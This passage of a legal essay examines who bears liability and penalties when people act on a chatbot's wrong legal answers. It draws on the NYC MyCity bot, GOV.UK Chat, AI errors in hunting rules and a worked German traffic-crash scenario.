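The objection is strongest when a claimant treats the false answer as a manufacturing defect, a departure from the product's own design. American manufacturers are liable for these defects even if they were careful. A California court used similar language in Fluor v. Jeppesen (1985), a case about a chart that omitted the highest ground near an airfield, contrary to the chartmaker's own standards. No developer intends its chatbot to invent rules, so by this reasoning every invented rule would be a defect.

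A design claim is harder to win, because the claimant has to show that another design would have been better overall. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 fire-safety questions and gets 300 wrong. A stricter version checks official texts, refuses 900 of the questions and gets 100 wrong. If 20% of the people it refuses then guess wrongly, the total is 280 wrong conclusions, slightly fewer than before. If 40% do, the total is 460, and the stricter design is worse.

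Some claimants could meet this test. The Korean fire-law experiments by Chae and colleagues are good evidence that a fire-safety chatbot should look up the official text, although a real search would miss some of the passages the chatbot needs. A company that used a good search would have a strong defence even if one answer was wrong. The guest would then have to prove something close to carelessness, so product liability would lose much of its advantage over negligence.

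Under the European directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, considering its presentation and foreseeable use. The directive does not require proof of a better design. Few people would expect a general chatbot to be right about every fire rule in every country. People could reasonably expect more of a service that advertises answers checked against the current fire code, so the same false sentence could be evidence of a defect in that service but not in the chatbot.

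## Fines, crashes and wrong advice from public bodies

Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may break the law. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that slower vehicles must always yield, and she hits a car coming from the right. She may have a claim against the company that runs the chatbot, but she has violated § 8 of the StVO. The authorities can fine her, and the other driver can demand compensation.

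### Why a chatbot's answer is no defence

Criminal law generally distinguishes mistakes of fact from mistakes of law. A traveller who does not know that her bag contains cocaine has a defence to a charge of knowingly possessing it, but a traveller who knows it is cocaine and believes that possession is legal does not. Under section 2.02(9) of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have used for their criminal laws, prosecutors normally do not have to prove that defendants knew, or should have known, that their conduct was an offence.

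The usual justification for not accepting ignorance of the law as an excuse is that people could otherwise escape a law by claiming not to know it. The commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Ignorance or mistake of law; belief that conduct not legally prohibited* accepts this, but also includes the legal scholar Herbert Packer's objection that the criminal law now bans much conduct that "does not carry its own warning of illegality". For example, most people know without a statute that stealing is wrong, but nobody can work out by conscience whether the car from the left or the right goes first at an unmarked intersection.

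Prosecutors often do not have to prove a guilty state of mind for minor offences. Section 2.05 of the Code removes that requirement for most "violations", its lowest class of offence. In a typical speeding case, the prosecutor has to prove only the speed and the limit, so a chatbot's wrong answer about the limit would not affect the verdict.

German law is more lenient. An authority can fine a driver only if the driver acted intentionally or negligently, and a person is not to blame for a mistake about the law that they could not have avoided. But licensed drivers had to learn the right-before-left rule for their test, so a court would almost certainly decide that this driver could have avoided her mistake.

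Even a lawyer's advice is usually no defence. The Model Penal Code makes no exception for it because lawyers and clients could collude, although its drafters conceded that some clients would suffer unfairly. In Schenker (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company could not escape a cartel fine by showing that a law firm had approved its conduct. Relying on a chatbot is an even weaker excuse, because users can reword a question until they get the answer they want.

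### Whether it can reduce the penalty

In mid-2026, police in Zabrze, Poland, caught a 30-year-old driving 14 km/h over the limit and offered him the standard fine of 100 złoty. While they checked his details, he consulted a popular AI tool, which advised him not to accept the fine on the spot. He refused, and a court fined him 800 złoty, according to WP Finanse's *Odmówił mandatu, bo zaufał AI. Zapłaci osiem razy więcej* (2026).

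The AI tool may not have misstated the law, since Polish drivers are entitled to refuse a fine and go to court. The advice was bad because the police had a radar reading and the court can impose a much higher fine, a risk the police stressed in a statement carried by 24Kurier's *Posłuchał AI w czasie kontroli. Zapłaci ośmiokrotnie wyższą karę*. The police did not publish what the driver typed or whether the reply mentioned this risk. Nothing in their account suggests that the court punished him for using AI.

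Some hunters in Idaho shot ducks before the season opened because an AI search result gave the wrong date. *Artificial Intelligence Fools Hunters Into Shooting Ducks On The Wrong Day* (Heinz, 2025) reports that the state's wildlife agency found the search engine had taken dates from a proposal that officials later changed. In another case, AI had added a different state's fishing rules to a summary for an Idaho river with a similar name.

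Reports differ on the consequences. Phillips's *Don't trust AI for hunting and fishing regulations; go to the source* reports the agency's warning that such errors have led to citations and that bad information from the internet "is no excuse". But American Hunter's *Game Departments Warning Hunters About AI-Generated Misinformation* (2025) describes hunters who showed wardens the false result on their phones and got only warnings, because the problem was new. Both could be true of different hunters. If so, officers can be lenient when a hunter shows them a chatbot's wrong answer, but hunters cannot count on it.

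People who blame a chatbot may also be wrong about what happened. In *TFL* (2025), a thread on a British forum about traffic penalties, a motorcyclist wrote that ChatGPT had told him the Silvertown Tunnel in London was free. He received a £90 penalty for not paying a £2.50 charge. Another user suggested asking the authority to cancel it as a one-off. The motorcyclist then realised that he had asked by voice, and that ChatGPT had apparently transcribed the name as "Silverthorn Tunnel". The story is anonymous, but it shows why someone seeking leniency should save and read the conversation before complaining.

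Under British tax law's more formal test, a taxpayer can avoid some penalties by showing a "reasonable excuse", but relying on someone else counts only if the taxpayer took reasonable care. In the Upper Tribunal's *Hill and McCracken v HMRC* (2026), two men penalised over official demands for information blamed an adviser. They lost on this point because, according to Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC*, they had not questioned repeated warnings from the tax authority, HMRC, or asked for clarification when the advice changed. By the same reasoning, a taxpayer who asked a chatbot and then read the official guidance would have a better excuse than one who ignored HMRC's letters because a chatbot told her to.

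### When the wrong advice came from an official

Under the older common law, even official advice was no defence. The government could prosecute someone for conduct that a prosecutor or police officer had wrongly called legal, as *The Mistake of Law Defense*, by Chin, Fontaine and colleagues, explains. The US Supreme Court restricted such prosecutions. In Cox v. Louisiana (1965), it overturned a protester's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police had allowed the demonstration across the street from it.

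Section 2.04(3)(b) of the Model Penal Code also protects people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved invalid or wrong. The statement must be in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the person or body legally responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing that law. Defendants must prove that they more likely than not meet these conditions. Section 2.05 does not remove this defence for minor violations, so the defence could apparently help a driver even where the offence requires no guilty state of mind.

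The defence has strict limits. A Hawaii appeals court refused it to a defendant who had relied on a 911 operator, because operators are not responsible for interpreting or enforcing the law. One court quoted in *§ 13.02 When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense* judges reliance by who gave the advice, which point of law it concerned and exactly what the adviser said.

Julio Marrero, a federal prison guard, carried a pistol because he thought a state exemption for "peace officers" covered him. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), reproduced on Justia, New York's highest court denied him a mistake-of-law defence because he had misread the statute, which did not itself permit his conduct. A chatbot that retrieves a city's official page and misinterprets it makes a similar mistake. The page is an official statement, but the wrong paraphrase may not be, especially if a private company runs the chatbot.

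English courts generally treat wrong official advice as a reason for a lighter sentence, not an acquittal. In Surrey County Council v Battersby (1965), a woman who looked after other people's children committed an offence by not notifying the council, even though a council officer had told her she did not need to. But a court can stop a prosecution that would be an abuse of process, as happened in Postermobile v Brent (1997), where the council prosecuted a company for putting up advertisements that the council's own planning officers had said needed no consent.

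### When the state need not keep its word

A person who followed official advice may want the benefit the official told them they would get, as well as to avoid punishment. The leading American case on this is the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990).

Charles Richmond received a disability pension from his work for the Navy and wanted to earn extra money without losing it. Navy staff told him, orally and in writing, how much he could earn, but they used an out-of-date rule. He followed their advice, earned too much under the current rule and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the US Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if a statute authorises them. Otherwise, officials could spend public money without Congress's approval by giving wrong advice.

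This rule is compatible with the defence in the Model Penal Code. Suppose a tax official wrongly tells a woman that she can deduct an expense, so she claims the deduction and pays $1,000 less tax. She still owes the $1,000, but she may be able to avoid a penalty.

English law protects legitimate expectations, but in MFK Underwriting, a 1990 tax case, the High Court required a clear and unqualified statement from the authority and full disclosure by the taxpayer. Even then, a public body generally cannot bind itself to act beyond its legal powers. EU law similarly requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source, and does not protect expectations that contradict a clear EU rule. Few chatbot conversations would meet these conditions, because users leave out facts and the answers come with warnings.

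Penalties are easier to challenge. VATupdate (2024) describes a British business that had trouble with its VAT returns after HMRC wrongly said it needed opening balances. A tribunal reduced the business's late-filing penalties to zero, partly because of that advice.

### Automated tax guidance

Public bodies gave automated legal guidance before they had language models. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined the Interactive Tax Assistant of the IRS, the US tax agency. This program asks taxpayers a fixed series of questions and then tells them, for instance, whether they can deduct an expense.

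Blank and Osofsky mainly criticise what they call simplexity, which means presenting complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple. A plain answer is easier to use than an explanation of conflicting court decisions, but it can lead some people to claim too much and others to give up deductions they are entitled to. Wealthier taxpayers can pay an adviser to explain the uncertainty and argue for the more favourable reading, while people who use the free tool may not know that the law is open to argument.

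The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant also gives users little protection from penalties if its answers are wrong. A US statute requires the IRS to cancel penalties caused by its wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and provided accurate information. The IRS warns users that the tool's answers do not count as such advice. Blank and Osofsky studied automated guidance across the federal government, and in 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States then recommended that agencies consider accepting good-faith reliance on such guidance as a defence to penalties, and that they tell users what they decide.

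Such a promise would be easier to keep for a questionnaire than for a chatbot. The IRS can enter the same answers again and see what the program told the taxpayer. A language model may reply differently the second time, so the agency would have to store conversations or let users download an official copy.

### New York City's MyCity bot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the rules. It used Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

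When journalists from The Markup tested New York City's AI chatbot in March 2024, it told them that employers could take their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The first two are illegal, and so is the third except in rare circumstances. Quartz found on the city's own website that discrimination against voucher holders had been illegal since 2008, so the voucher error was not due to a recent change in the law.

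Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city kept the bot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, and officials added a notice telling users to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked whether the bot could be used for professional business advice, the bot answered yes. The city later corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer.

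Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The bot was a small part of the MyCity project, which had cost $100 million by the time of the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*.

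Neither of The Markup's reports names a business that got into trouble by following the bot. New York's version of the official-statement defence, published by the New York State Senate, requires an interpretation "officially made or issued" by a body with legal authority to administer, enforce or interpret the law in question. An employer who took workers' tips would have had a weak case, because the state labour department, not the city, enforces tip law. A landlord who rejected a tenant with a voucher would have had a better argument, because the city enforces its own rule on vouchers. But the defence covers only criminal liability, so the tenant could still have sued. Relying on the bot would also have been harder to defend as reasonable after the city added its notice.

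### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat with about 1,000 people before opening it to everyone. The chatbot answers questions using the government's website. In the trial results, published in January 2024, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the agency judged that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK and found a few cases of fabrication.

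GOV.UK Chat carried a warning that its answers could be wrong, but some trial users underestimated the risk because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A public body's warning may therefore be less effective than a private company's, although courts could decide that both give users equally good reason to check. The problem will affect more people if the government releases the new assistants it plans to develop with Meta and Anthropic. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the government announced these partnerships in January 2026, and that chatbots in an Open Data Institute test rarely replied that they didn't know an answer.

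### One crash and who pays for it

Suppose a German motoring club offers its paying members a chatbot built on an outside developer's language model. In 2027, after the new EU product liability rules take effect, a member asks who has priority at an unmarked intersection. The chatbot replies that slower vehicles must always yield. The next day she sees a car approaching slowly from the right, expects it to stop, and hits it.

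The other driver breaks his wrist. His treatment, lost wages and pain and suffering come to €15,000, and the damage to his car to €7,000. Repairing her own car costs €5,000, and her insurance premiums rise by €900 over the next few years. The usual German fine for failing to give way and causing damage is €120. The other amounts are invented, and the table assumes that she was entirely to blame.

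| Loss | Who pays first | Possible claim against the club or developer | Where the claim is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (€120) | The driver | Contract claim against the club | She had to know the rule to get her licence |
| Other driver's injuries and car (€22,000) | The driver's liability insurer, which also reimburses his health insurer and employer | Product liability or negligence claim against either company | A court may treat the answer as information, not a product, or find that the companies took reasonable care |
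| Insurer's payment (€22,000) | The driver's liability insurer | Claim for a contribution from either company, if it is also liable to the other driver | A court may decide that the driver should bear the whole loss |
| Driver's car (€5,000) | Her comprehensive insurer, if she has one, or the driver herself | Contract claim against the club, or product liability or negligence claim against either company | Her own carelessness may reduce the claim to nothing |
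| Higher premiums (€900) | The driver | Contract claim against the club | Other claims generally do not cover purely financial losses |

The injured man has the simplest route to compensation. German law requires drivers to have liability insurance and lets him claim directly from the driver's insurer. He does not have to prove what she read or why the chatbot was wrong, so he has little reason to sue the club or developer. The insurer generally can't make her repay the money if she was only ordinarily careless.

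Because she injured someone, she could face a charge of causing bodily harm by negligence, which is a crime in Germany, in addition to the fine. Prosecutors might drop the case in return for a payment because of the chatbot's answer, but the answer would not mean that she had driven carefully.

The insurer has the most money at stake. If a court held the club or developer liable to the injured man as well, it could divide the loss according to how much each side contributed to the crash. If the company were 20% responsible, it would owe the insurer €4,400. But the court might decide that a licensed driver's failure to yield outweighed anything a chatbot had told her the day before, and set the company's share at zero. Expert evidence would also be expensive, though an insurer with many similar cases could reuse it.

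If the driver sues the club for breach of contract, she has to prove that it breached the contract by giving her false information. German law then generally presumes that the club was at fault unless it proves otherwise. She can also claim purely financial losses. In 1996 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a tax adviser may have to compensate a client even for a fine that resulted from bad advice. But the club could reply that it sold access to a chatbot, not professional advice, and that it had told her in its terms to check the answers. If a court reduced her claims by 80% for her own carelessness, she would get €1,000 for the car, €180 for the premiums and €24 for the fine.

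### The same answer from a transport authority

Now suppose that the false answer came from the chatbot of the transport authority responsible for traffic rules. Her defence against the fine would be stronger, because German courts generally let citizens rely on information from the competent authority. She would still have to explain why she trusted the answer over what she had learned for her driving test. A visitor from a country with a different priority rule would have a more convincing explanation. In a US state that follows the Model Penal Code, she would also have to prove that the chatbot's automated reply was an "official interpretation".

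The injured man would still claim from her insurer. German public bodies are liable for their officials' careless breaches of duty only if the officials owed that duty to the injured person, and an authority owes its duty to give correct information mainly to the person who asked. If the breach was merely negligent, the authority also pays only when the victim can't get compensation elsewhere, and this man can get it from the insurer. The insurer would therefore find it harder to make the authority share the cost.

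The driver gains the most from the change. Liability for wrong official information can cover purely financial loss, so she could claim for the premiums, and perhaps the fine, without a contract. She would have to show that someone at the authority was careless, for example by releasing the bot without testing it on basic priority rules. A court could still reduce her compensation if she was careless too.

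In a 1986 precedent, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed compensation without proof of fault for traffic lights that had shown green in conflicting directions. The driver could compare the bot to those lights, but a green light directs drivers as they reach the crossing, while the bot answered a question the day before. The ruling also relied on the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia, and not every German state has the same law.

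Product liability may be harder to use against the authority than against the club, because the EU rules cover only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a free public service may not count as one. The developer that sold the authority its language model could still be liable. If a US federal agency had run the bot, she would probably have no claim against the agency, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation.
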